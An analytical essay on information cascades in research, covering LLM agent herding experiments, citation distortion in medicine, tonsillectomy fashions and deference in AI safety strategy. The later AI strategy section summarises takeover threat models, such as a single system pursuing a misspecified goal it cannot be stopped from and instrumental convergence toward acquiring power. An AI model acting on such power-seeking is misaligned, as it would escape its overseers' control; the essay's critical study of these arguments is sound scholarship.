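AI agents now do a growing share of research, so their herding matters in its own right, and it is cheap to run thousands of them in many separate worlds. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the music experiment with 13 AI models and 168,480 agents. The songs were new. Each agent picked four by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in the same world.

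Every model's choices shifted from those it made independently when it could see the counts. When the songs appeared in random order, the agents' recommendations shifted on average about nine times as far as people's downloads had. When the songs appeared in order of popularity, they shifted about four times as far. With ranked songs, the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did, for all 13 models. A reanalysis of the original human data had found that popularity moved closer to appeal as more people chose. Hashemi and colleagues found that the AI populations were less able to correct themselves in this way.

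The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to music while agents read lyrics. GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did when the songs were ranked, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, strayed more than eight times as far. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to herd less. Stronger models have appeared since, and if the trend continues, they should herd less than these averages suggest.

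### AI agents choosing papers to read

Chupilkin's experiment, published in September 2026, is the closest to a research community. He gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles from the 2025 *American Economic Review* and asked each agent which papers it would read in full, with no limit on the number. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and each started with no memory. They belonged to ten communities of 100 and chose one after another. In five communities, agents saw how many earlier members had chosen each paper, and in the other five they saw no counts.

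| Outcome | Counts hidden | Counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Different papers chosen in an average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Different papers chosen across all five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Mean Gini coefficient of attention | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Papers that received 80 per cent of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, would be 0 if agents chose every paper equally often and close to 1 if they all chose a single paper. Some of the narrowing might have come from agents choosing fewer papers when they saw counts. Chupilkin checked this by randomly removing choices until every community had the same total, and the Gini coefficients hardly changed.

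Chance differences in early popularity also lasted longer when agents could see the counts. If a paper was ten percentage points more popular than usual among a community's first ten agents, it stayed about three points more popular among the next ninety. When agents couldn't see the counts, it stayed only 0.2 points more popular.

Chupilkin then chose which papers got an early lead. He took twenty papers of middling popularity and set up ten pairs of new communities, with ten agents in each community. In one community of each pair, ten papers started with five selections and the other ten with none. He swapped the two sets of papers in the other community, so that he could compare the same paper with and without a head start. Agents chose a paper 60.00 per cent of the time when it had a head start and 14.45 per cent of the time when it did not. The gap was slightly wider among the last five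 agents than among the first five.

That is a very large effect for five imaginary readers, and the design may have enlarged it. At the start, only the ten boosted papers had any selections, a sharper split in popularity than real fields usually have. Even the paper that every agent had chosen in the first experiment started at zero. An agent could easily have taken a zero to mean that earlier agents had looked at a paper and passed it over, so the gap probably reflects both a gain for the boosted papers and a loss for the others.

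The effect was milder in the first experiment, where the overall ranking of the papers was nearly the same with and without visible counts (a correlation of 0.953). The agents shared a model and read the same abstracts, so the first few to choose mostly picked papers that the rest would have liked anyway, and the counts then reinforced those shared preferences. Seventeen papers that some agent would otherwise have read went unread when counts were visible, but the favourites stayed much the same. Early choices might matter more in a field whose pioneers had unusual or divided tastes.

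This was also not a cascade in the strict sense. The agents had no private signals to ignore, since they all saw the same abstracts, and Chupilkin recorded what they chose to read, not what they believed. Choosing a paper also didn't commit an agent to spending time reading it. Agranov and colleagues found that redundant information about others' choices made people more accurate, but nobody can tell whether such information improved these agents' reading lists, because a reading list has no correct answer. The agents' choices correlated only modestly with the papers' citations (0.29 without counts and 0.24 with them) and hardly at all with their downloads, which is a reason not to treat these agents as a model of human economists.

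*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested whether AI models could reproduce human experiments, including one in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product that takes time to arrive. No model reproduced all of that experiment's findings. In some cases, agents with inside information failed to act on it, so later agents had nothing to learn from.

### Narrow ideas without any copying

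AI agents may converge on similar ideas even when they cannot see one another. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power. The study combined five language models with five ways of organising the work, such as having agents criticise their own drafts or compete in tournaments. Each agent started from five related papers, and most could search for more. Tang and Yang told the agents to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before".

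Tang and Yang used a text model to place each idea at a point in space, with similar ideas close together. Within a research area, the AI ideas lay 7.5 per cent closer to one another than human papers did, and they were more tightly clustered in all 12 fields except mathematics. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The AI ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the most common keywords in each field the following year, and the human papers covered 36.5 per cent.

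Mixing models would not have solved the problem, because ideas from different models were still closer together than human papers were. A stronger model did not clearly help either. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the most tightly clustered ideas.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had little besides the five papers and a search engine. A human author who cites one of the papers may have come to it from a different subject, with her own laboratory and a half-finished project. But this difference may be part of the explanation, because copies of a few models, unlike people, bring nearly the same private signals to the literature.

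Authors who write similar papers without influencing one another are not herding by Hirshleifer and Teoh's definition, but a historian who found many such papers might still suspect a cascade. A single agent can also stop exploring too soon, with nobody to follow. In the trial runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often explored too little before committing to an approach. The researchers therefore barred them from writing a paper for the first 48 hours, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still settled on unpromising approaches too quickly.

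### From the laboratory to a research field

These experiments are good for studying how agreement begins. An experimenter can give an idea a head start at random, repeat the process several times from the same starting point and compare the outcomes, which archival research can't do. The results make it likely that early accidents affect which research gets attention, at least when the work is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

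These experiments are weaker evidence about experts. Most of the human subjects were students or teenagers, and the urn games needed no special knowledge. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, cite an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals. So professional experience doesn't always prevent cascades. But experts in a research field, unlike the traders, have an informed opinion about whose evidence is good. That could protect a field if the opinion is accurate, but if it rests on reputation, everyone may end up following the same few people.

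Participants in these experiments also could not argue with one another. If a student in the urn game had been able to point out that the third guess merely copied the first two, the cascade might have ended. Agranov and colleagues came closest to open science by making all the draws public, but a draw from an urn needs no interpretation, while scientists can disagree about what an experiment measured. In experiments where people exchange reasons, cascades might be less common, or one persuasive speaker might be able to start one.

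The largest omission from these experiments is time. Agranov and colleagues' sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and subjects lost nothing by changing their minds between rounds, whereas a researcher who changes her mind may have to abandon a method she spent ten years learning and the grant that pays her students. The subjects also had no colleagues to disappoint and no role in choosing their successors. The experiments can therefore test whether people start to follow one another, but they cannot reproduce the pressures that might keep researchers following one another for thirty years.

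## What citation records and medical history show

A wrong cascade, a correct consensus and a crowded, well-funded field look much alike from outside. In all three, papers accumulate, most citations are favourable and newcomers keep arriving, so a historian has to look for other evidence to tell them apart.

| What to look for | Wrong cascade | Correct consensus | Crowded, well-funded field |
|---|---|---|---|
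| Evidence behind the idea | A few early results, and later papers that add little | New results from separate groups keep agreeing | Many results, but few that test the central idea |
| Contrary results | People who learn of them reconsider | People know of them and have answered them | People know of them and carry on |
| Money or leaders change, but the evidence does not | Little effect | Little effect | People leave, or new people come in |
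| Places that learn separately | May differ until good evidence reaches them all | Agree | Differ with local funding and rules |

A correct cascade would leave the same traces as a wrong one until somebody tested the idea properly.

The amount of independent evidence in a field is also hard to measure. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists who share methods, data and collaborators confirm one another's findings more often and grow more confident, although such confirmations are weaker evidence. Suppose five laboratories test an idea that has even odds of being sound, each using a test that is right 60 per cent of the time, and all five results support it. If the tests are independent, the idea now has an 88 per cent chance of being sound. If all five use the same reagent and their results would always agree, they count as one test,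 and the chance is 60 per cent.

### A claim about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through the English-language papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical research. The claim is that muscle fibres in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β-amyloid, a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this β-amyloid injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had called this likely or established. Greenberg examined the basis for the belief and did no experiments to test whether it was true.

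He searched 766 papers for statements about the protein and its precursors in this disease, and found them in 242. He recorded each statement and the papers it cited, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with original data. The resulting network contained 675 citations and covered everything published on the claim up to October 2007.

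Ten papers had original data on the disputed claim. Four supported it, and six refuted or weakened it. All four supportive papers came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four gave the number of affected fibres, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β-amyloid from its precursor protein. Three of the contrary papers came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

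Later authors cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94 per cent of the citations went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each contrary one. The leading laboratory had published two of the six contrary papers itself, and these were cited no more often than the others. One of them found immune cells producing β-amyloid in other inflammatory muscle diseases too. Its authors later cited other data papers on β-amyloid 104 times but never cited this one.

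Researchers left out the contrary papers without rebutting them, and a handful of review articles made the omission easy to copy. Greenberg counted every chain of citations leading from one paper to another, and 95 per cent of the chains ran through four reviews by the same research group. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive chains and 28 critical ones. Counting chains exaggerates the imbalance, because chains multiply quickly in any network. If ten papers cite a review and ten others cite each of those, 110 chains already lead to the review. Counting individual citations is fairer, and the result is still lopsided, with 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones.

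Some papers also misreported the findings they cited. One contrary paper reported no β-amyloid or precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. A related idea, that β-amyloid builds up before the muscle shows other damage, began as a hypothesis. Later authors stated it as fact and cited the papers that had only proposed it, without any new experiment in between. Authors offered 37 citations in support of this idea, nine of them to papers that did not discuss the timing.

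Greenberg then estimated how much the omissions mattered by simulating a network in which every paper making a supportive statement also acknowledged the equivalent contrary evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six contrary papers ranked among the network's authorities, alongside the supportive ones. This ranking measures how prominent the papers would have been, which is only a rough guide to what readers would have believed.

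### From citations to grants

Greenberg also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research, for 27 grant proposals that discussed the claim. The agency released nine, all of them funded, and eight contained biased or invented citations. Of their 23 citations to the original data, 20 were to supportive papers, two wrongly presented a contrary paper as supportive, and one acknowledged contrary findings. One applicant justified studying β-amyloid by stating that it accumulates early in the disease, but one of the two papers cited for this had called it a hypothesis and the other had called it likely.

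Greenberg suggested that the belief might have been an information cascade. Much of the pattern fits, since more than a hundred later papers repeated a claim from a few early papers by one laboratory. But in a cascade people overrule their private signals, and many of these authors probably had none and deferred to a review they had read. Greenberg also noted that repeating an accepted claim makes it easier to publish and win grants, a motive the cascade model leaves out.

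He also doubted that cascades in medicine are as fragile as the theory predicts, because contradicted claims may persist there. In the model, a public result reaches everyone who chooses after it. Here, the six contrary papers were in print, but no review mentioned them, so a researcher who learned the subject from reviews would have had no chance to reconsider. We can therefore learn little from this case about how researchers would have responded to contrary evidence they had seen.

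Greenberg also studied only one case, chosen partly because so many people accepted the claim. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar network around an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The review examined the citations in 51 follow-up studies and found that the studies mostly cited one another. Only two cited an article that questioned whether the operation works. But the review draws its categories from Greenberg and calls the operation's supporters "believers", so it is not a neutral second test.

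A rough 2019 estimate based on Greenberg's case put the grants justified by the β-amyloid claim at about $10 million over 15 years, and suggested that cascades might waste billions of dollars of academic grants a year. That is about $670,000 a year for one claim, so wasting even $1 billion a year would take about 1,500 equally expensive claims circulating at once, and nobody has counted how many there are. The $10 million was not necessarily all wasted either, because a project that starts from a doubtful claim can still produce useful results. The estimate shows only that the cost could be large.

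### Critics whom readers cite as supporters

The contrary papers on β-amyloid went almost uncited. Letrud and Hernes (2019) found in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* that a critique can also fail when hundreds of people cite it. They studied the *Hawthorne effect*, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. The name comes from a Western Electric factory where, in the 1920s and 1930s, workers supposedly produced more whether the lights were turned up or down.

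Letrud and Hernes chose three well-cited critiques of the effect. Franke and Kaul reanalysed the factory's data in 1978 and agreed in passing with earlier critics. In 1992, Jones found little or no evidence of the effect in the data. Wickström and Bendix argued in 2000 that the original studies had not shown the effect, and that the term was too vague to be useful. Letrud and Hernes then retrieved 613 articles that cited these papers and judged whether each one affirmed the effect.

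| Critique | Affirmed the effect | Affirmed it and cited the critique as support | Neutral | Rejected the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul | 197 | 189 | 63 | 17 |
| Jones | 103 | 60 | 19 | 18 |
| Wickström and Bendix | 168 | 155 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 468 | 404 | 105 | 40 |

The affirming articles outnumber the rejecting ones by almost twelve to one. The critiques may still have persuaded their readers, because a researcher who stops believing in the Hawthorne effect usually has no reason to mention it again. If one persuaded reader in fifty went on to write about the effect, the 40 rejecting articles would represent 2,000 people who had changed their minds. Letrud and Hernes concede that the persuaded may even be the majority. But newcomers learn about the effect from published articles, where it looks well supported.

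Of the affirming articles, 404 (86 per cent) cited a critique as though it supported the Hawthorne effect, often just by referring to it when describing steps taken to avoid the effect in their own study. Most of these authors had probably not read the critique or had not understood it. The remaining articles were much more evenly split, with 64 affirming the effect and 40 rejecting it. Some of the 64 reported the criticism correctly but still treated the effect as real. Caution may explain this as well as stubbornness does, because an author can warn readers about a possible Hawthorne effect in one sentence.

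The cascade model assumes that everyone reads a public result correctly, so its prediction of fragility holds only for criticism that people read and understand. Here, someone who judged the critiques by how other papers used them would have counted them as evidence *for* the effect, and each new citation like this would have made the next reader more confident. A critic who wants to break a cascade therefore has to make the conclusion hard to miss, preferably in the title, and then get it into the reviews and textbooks that people read. But all three critiques concern a single vague idea that many people find plausible from their own experience. Criticism of a precise claim about a drug or a particle might be harder to misreport.

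### Tonsillectomy

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that surgical fashions may be cascades, because doctors rely on what their colleagues do. Economists have used tonsillectomy, removal of the tonsils, as an example since the theory's early days. The historian Dwyer-Hemmings (2018) reports in *‘A Wicked Operation’?* that surgeons performed it on more than 80,000 British schoolchildren in 1927. By the late 1950s, a fifth of British children had the operation by age 14. Twenty years later, the prevailing view was that it had been a dangerous fad.

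The regional figures first suggested a cascade. The physician J. A. Glover compared English school districts in the 1930s and found differences in surgery rates that the children's health could not explain. In 1936–38 surgeons operated on 5 per cent of schoolchildren in the district with the highest rate and 0.1 per cent in the one with the lowest. If a few respected doctors in each district had set the local custom and the others had copied them, the rates would have varied in much the same way.

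Later evidence fits the model less well. van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy*, reviewed 21 studies from 12 countries. One compared two socially similar Scottish regions in the 1960s. The average rates were 10.4 and 13.0 operations per 1,000 children, but rates *within* regions ran from 6.2 to 15.8. If doctors had been copying their neighbours, they should have differed less within a region than between regions. (Each region might have contained several smaller circles of doctors, each with its own custom, but then the theory becomes hard to test.)

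In another study that van Munster and colleagues describe, doctors judged that 61 per cent of 1,000 children needed a tonsillectomy. After three rounds of re-examination by other doctors, the figure had risen to 94 per cent. The doctors seem to have been following a shared rule of thumb, that a good share of any group of children must have bad tonsils, more than copying one another.

Surgeons' own experience also seemed to support the operation, because children got better after their tonsils were removed. But most children outgrow throat infections anyway, so surgeons would have seen the same improvement if the operation did nothing. In a wrong cascade, people suppress private doubts. Many of these surgeons probably had no doubts, because each had drawn the same mistaken lesson from their own patients. Pooling their impressions, which would correct a wrong cascade, would only have made them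 more certain. They needed to compare their patients with children who kept their tonsils.

Financial and institutional incentives also encouraged tonsillectomy. Dwyer-Hemmings points out that many doctors earned a fee for each operation into the 1940s. School medical inspections, which began in 1908, brought far more children to their attention, and the operation helped to justify the new specialty of ear, nose and throat surgery. Dwyer-Hemmings gives more weight to these incentives than to the "focal theory" of the time. Under that theory, infected tonsils could spread disease throughout the body, so a surgeon could blame them for almost any illness. Doctors also faced pressure to conform. When one told the Royal Society of Medicine that he had only partly removed his own child's tonsils, colleagues shouted their disapproval.

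T. B. Layton, a surgeon at Guy's Hospital in London, published against routine tonsillectomy from 1914, some sixty years before opinion turned. That is a long time for a cascade to last if cascades are fragile. But Layton was offering a clinical opinion, and good public evidence came late. The first randomised trial appeared in 1963 and found that the operation did help children with recurrent throat and ear infections. Surgeons' mistake was to extend it to a great many children who did not need it.

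Polio provides a better test. In the 1940s epidemiologists linked the operation to a severe form of the disease, and after an epidemic in 1947 the Ministry of Health advised doctors not to operate during outbreaks. Official figures show 96,262 operations in 1948 and 69,449 in 1949, but part of that fall occurred because the 1948 total included operations postponed from the year before. In 1961 a question in Parliament cited an annual figure of 200,000, though that may cover a wider group of patients. A public warning could apparently make doctors delay the operation without persuading them that it was unnecessary.

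If the districts differed because they had fallen into separate cascades, good evidence should have narrowed the differences. Doctors agreed on stricter criteria in 1984, and two trials in the early 2000s found no major benefit from surgery for children with milder symptoms. Yet van Munster and colleagues found no evidence that better guidelines had reduced the variation. Between 2005 and 2010, the English area with the highest rate still had seven times as many operations per child as the area with the lowest. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* cites a 2015 government report of a 6.5-fold difference between Australian areas.

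Comparing the highest area with the lowest exaggerates the variation, since a few unusual places determine the result. In English figures published in 2012, a sixfold gap shrank to about threefold once analysts excluded the extremes. Few of the studies allowed for differences in income, insurance or access to surgeons. Even so, variation that persists after decades of trials and guidelines probably has causes other than a shortage of public evidence. Copying may have helped the operation spread in the early years, when nobody had tested it, but fees, professional interests and misleading experience better explain why it lasted so long.

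### When a leading scientist dies

In most of these cases incentives and information changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. The early death of a prominent scientist is closer to a natural experiment, because it can change who runs a field without providing new evidence about whether the field's ideas are true.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened in the life sciences after star scientists died. In Duede and Evans's summary, the star's long-time collaborators contributed less to the field afterwards, while people who had never worked with the star contributed notably more. The newcomers tended to draw on different scientific approaches, and their papers were cited disproportionately often. Many fields then moved in new directions.

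A pure cascade would not explain why outsiders entered the field after the death. The death did not change the record of who had adopted which idea, so anyone relying on that record should have kept making the same choice. Outsiders must already have had ideas they thought worth pursuing, and something other than doubt about those ideas had kept them out.

That obstacle may have been gatekeeping. Duede and Evans cite the study as evidence that new work emerges only where the star's former students do not control the top journals and grant panels. This matches the model in which senior scientists choose successors who share their views. But a leader can also deter rivals without blocking them. Outsiders may have expected to lose to a brilliant competitor, or may not have wanted to attack someone they admired. The collaborators may have published less because they had lost a partner and perhaps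 a laboratory, not because their beliefs had changed.

The many citations to the newcomers suggest that other scientists were ready to use different ideas once those ideas appeared. The citations do not prove that the old ideas were wrong, since a new approach can attract attention just because more work remains to be done with it. They also do not rule out that the field first took up the star's ideas in a cascade.

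### Why narrowing is not enough

Scientists can also concentrate on fewer topics without misjudging anything. Hao and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools narrow the range of topics that scientists study. These tools are most useful where there are plenty of data, so a scientist who knew nothing of her colleagues' plans would still have a reason to choose a topic with plenty of data. The narrowing could therefore happen without a cascade, although AI agents in laboratory experiments do follow one another's choices.

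The history of AI contains a similar case. For decades most researchers worked on symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, and neglected neural networks, which learn from data. Duede and Evans describe how early successes with symbolic systems drew interest and funding away from neural networks. The choice made practical sense at the time because early computers lacked the power, storage and data that neural networks need, though some researchers may also have been following the crowd. The neglect may have lasted longer than it should have, but neural networks took over once the machines had improved, as one would expect if researchers had been responding to their tools all along.

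Narrowing can still harm a field. Duede and Evans argue that the first good datasets and software to become public can become standards and crowd out alternatives that are equally promising but harder to get working. Researchers then have fewer independent ways to discover a shared mistake. This is a payoff externality. Paying some researchers to work on the neglected topics might correct it, but publishing more evidence about the favoured ones will not. To show that a cascade also contributed, researchers would have to find scientists whose own results favoured a neglected topic but who dropped it because they took their colleagues' choices as evidence that they themselves were wrong.

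## Whether a few early writings set the agenda of AI strategy

AI strategy is research on which risks from advanced AI matter, when they might arrive and which interventions help. Some suspect that a handful of early writings determined what everyone else in the field worked on. A wrong cascade could last a long time in AI strategy because feedback from outcomes is slow, researchers can't quickly test most of the claims, and for years the field was so small that its members could easily see who had joined. Many members have also written publicly about whom they followed and why, which is more than Greenberg could learn from citations.

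The early writings are chiefly the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the book *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, 2025) reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers say they joined the field because of Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction.

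In the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the scenario that these texts share. In this scenario, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other system or any human. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended and cannot stop. In the usual toy example, a factory owner tells the system to maximise paperclip production, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips.

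In this scenario, the greatest danger is an accident with one very powerful system, so the most useful work is technical research on how to give such a system the right goals, and researchers have to finish it before anyone builds one. MIRI's supporters therefore worked on subjects such as *decision theory*, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. They gave less attention to persuading the world not to build the system, or to other dangers such as war between states.

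### Four claims in one

Anyone who says that these writings started a wrong cascade is making four claims, each of which rules out a different explanation of why people agreed.

| What has to be true | If it is false, people agreed because |
|---|---|
| The early case rested on thin evidence | The evidence was good from the start |
| Later entrants followed other people's choices without checking the case | They examined the arguments and accepted them |
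| Their own evidence would have led them elsewhere | They would have reached the same view alone |
| Good arguments, funding and selective recruitment explain the pattern less well | Something other than imitation brought like-minded people together |

The critic's claim holds only if all four of its parts are true. If each part independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the whole claim would have only a 24 per cent chance.

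### How thin the early case was

Garfinkel said in a 2018 talk that the published case for expecting a civilisation-ending accident was mostly *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, along with a handful of shorter pieces that raised similar concerns. Many AI researchers found the argument implausible, but hardly any had written a point-by-point rebuttal. Most of the texts also predated the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and others that described safety problems in terms working AI researchers recognised.

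He also objected to the content. He saw no clear reason to expect one system to leap ahead of all the others. In the toy examples, the system becomes capable before it receives its goal, whereas machine learning developers usually give a system feedback from the start, as it becomes capable. Machines had also learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can state precisely how to do either. The examples nonetheless assume that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to grasp because nobody can state them precisely.

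Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, published a long interview in which he took on another step of the case. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that most possible goals would give a capable system a reason to acquire power and resources. Garfinkel answered that a count of possible designs is a poor way to predict a real one. Most ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one arrangement has them all closed, but engineers do not choose among arrangements at random. What matters is whether the process that produces AI systems favours benign ones. (It might not. His objection defeats the argument from counting, but developers could still end up rewarding a system for seeking power.)

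Garfinkel found some newer arguments more plausible, but in 2020 many of them consisted of only a couple of blog posts from the previous year. He said he would not feel comfortable asking people to give millions of dollars or change careers based on those posts alone.

Garfinkel's account of the critics needs some correction. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, his online question session about the interview, Wei Dai objected to a slide suggesting that nobody had noticed the problems until recently. Dai had written for years on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, and linked to four of his own earlier criticisms. Garfinkel agreed, and said that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade before. The classic case also had defenders willing to argue in detail. One recorded 80 minutes of video in response to the interview, titled *A long reply to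 Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*.

So the detailed published case was thin in 2018, though it had met more criticism than Garfinkel first implied. The cascade model involves a different kind of thin evidence, private test results that only the first movers can see. Yudkowsky and Bostrom published their arguments, so later entrants could check them by thinking them through. If they failed to, hidden evidence was not the reason. The machines in question did not exist, so anyone who confidently dismissed the danger also had thin evidence.

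Garfinkel never concluded that people should leave the field. In the 2018 talk, he put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas" because they offered plausible ways to affect the long-term future and probably fewer than a hundred people were working on them with that aim. So a person can check the classic case, find it weak, and still have reason to join the field.

### Who followed whom

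The best-known complaint about copying concerns *AI timelines*, estimates of when AI will reach some high level of capability. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quoted a date had formed an independent impression. People might therefore be treating each other's views as separate evidence when those views all came from perhaps ten people, a number Clarke gave only as an example.

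Someone who hears a hundred opinions can learn much more from them if they are independent. Suppose each person's estimate is typically ten years off. The average of a hundred independent estimates would be only about one year off. If the hundred people are instead repeating ten independent sources, with ten people repeating each, the average would be about three years off. If the errors of those ten sources also have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same essays, the average would be more than seven years off.

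Clarke then ran a survey to find out whom people deferred to on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money or careers. In October 2022, respondents named the three people they deferred to most, in order, and could include themselves.

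Respondents' own views and Ajeya Cotra were each named at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew her forecasts from "bio anchors", comparisons between the computing needs of AI and those of biological systems. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general picture. Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano fell into one group, so three of the five most popular names were not fully separate sources.

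This is fair evidence that deference on timelines was concentrated, but poor evidence of how common deference was, because anyone could answer and people who had formed their own view may have been more eager to do so. One commenter pointed out that people also like to claim they have an "inside view". The line between deferring and judging is also vague, so one respondent might count an hour spent reading Cotra's report as forming an independent impression, while another would call it deference.

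The survey also fits the story about early writings less well than it first seems to. Bostrom was not among the five most popular names, and Yudkowsky was in the second tier. By 2022, the person others most often followed on timelines had built and published a detailed model. The early texts may still have led people to treat the arrival date of human-level AI as the question to ask, but a survey about dates can't show whether they did.

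First-person accounts better show how deference works. One reader of Clarke's post read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and thought the model of unfriendly AI made sense, but "was mostly deferring to Eliezer" because Yudkowsky seemed so much smarter about these things. In *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, a LessWrong post, the writer admits that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of a ten-to-twenty-year timeline came from what respected people seemed to think, and that those people might be in a "runaway information cascade", but still thought there was enough new information to justify changing one's mind.

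Another reader described tracing such a chain back to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Some of those people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later. Almost nobody in the chain could or would explain the reasoning, but the prediction was right, presumably because Hassabis knew what his company was doing.

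Other chains had no clear source. A commenter in Garfinkel's question session remembered people in 2016 and 2017 spending a lot of time interpreting a few cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. For a while everyone was excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though it was unclear which people these were or how short their timelines were.

Someone who reads the reasons for a claim may still be deferring to the person who made it. Another of Clarke's readers argued that a person who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons may believe it because of the speaker's standing, while thinking they were persuaded by the reasons. The speaker has also probably passed on only the arguments that favour the conclusion.

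Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory in 2016. When people asked why, he used to give a long answer about how the theory would reveal what kinds of agent are possible and therefore how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wishes he had instead said, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that and it seems interesting". He also knew the mathematics, and he still considers the long answer true. In his view, Yudkowsky had "founder effects" on the people trying to reduce the risk from AI, and they put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build the technology. He blames deference for this, and thinks that people could have avoided some of the harm by admitting that they were deferring.

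Other people who entered the field at about the same time chose machine learning over MIRI's approach. Rohin Shah wrote in Garfinkel's question session that he, Adam Gleave and Paul Christiano had all trained in other parts of computer science. He suspected that they had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought machine learning would do more good. He was responding to a claim he had sometimes heard, that people's views merely followed from their training. The three had evidently examined MIRI's approach closely enough to reject it.

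When Garfinkel began asking people in 2018 why they worried about AI, they gave quite diverse reasons, many of which had never appeared in print. People who had all copied the same two authors should have given similar reasons. But people would also give diverse reasons if they had adopted the conclusion first and looked for support later. Garfinkel proposed watching for "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while the reasons for it change. Benson-Tilsen describes the same habit in opponents of genetic engineering, who he suspects are often following society's judgement and switch to a new objection whenever someone answers the last one.

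On this evidence, copying was common, probably most of all for timelines, where a person can repeat a number without giving the reasons for it. But nobody has measured what share of newcomers to the field copied.

### What people would have thought on their own

Copying becomes a cascade only if people overrule something they privately know. Benson-Tilsen clearly deferred to others, but his account may not describe a cascade. He doesn't mention any result or argument of his own that pointed away from decision theory in 2016, and he liked the subject and had the skills for it.

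Wei Dai's reply to him comes closer to identifying contrary evidence. Dai listed several mistakes by Yudkowsky that he thought were obvious even at the time, and that he had argued against in posts and comments. According to Dai, Yudkowsky aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race. He believed that a small team could win such a race despite the extra work of making its AI safe. He underestimated how hard the problems were, even in decision theory, which Dai still considered far from solved in 2025. He also concentrated on one kind of disaster and neglected others, and wrote so confidently that readers deferred to him too much. Dai concluded that people who planned to spend a career on AI safety could have become experts on these questions before choosing what to work on.

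Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions would take a whole career, and that he could not have mastered them as "a kid starting to think" about how to help. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his strategic thinking, and that later entrants could build on what he had written. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background, and that people had wrongly trusted him to choose the direction too. Benson-Tilsen considered those explanations strong evidence of strategic ability. He maintained both that Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on the subject and that people had deferred to him too much.

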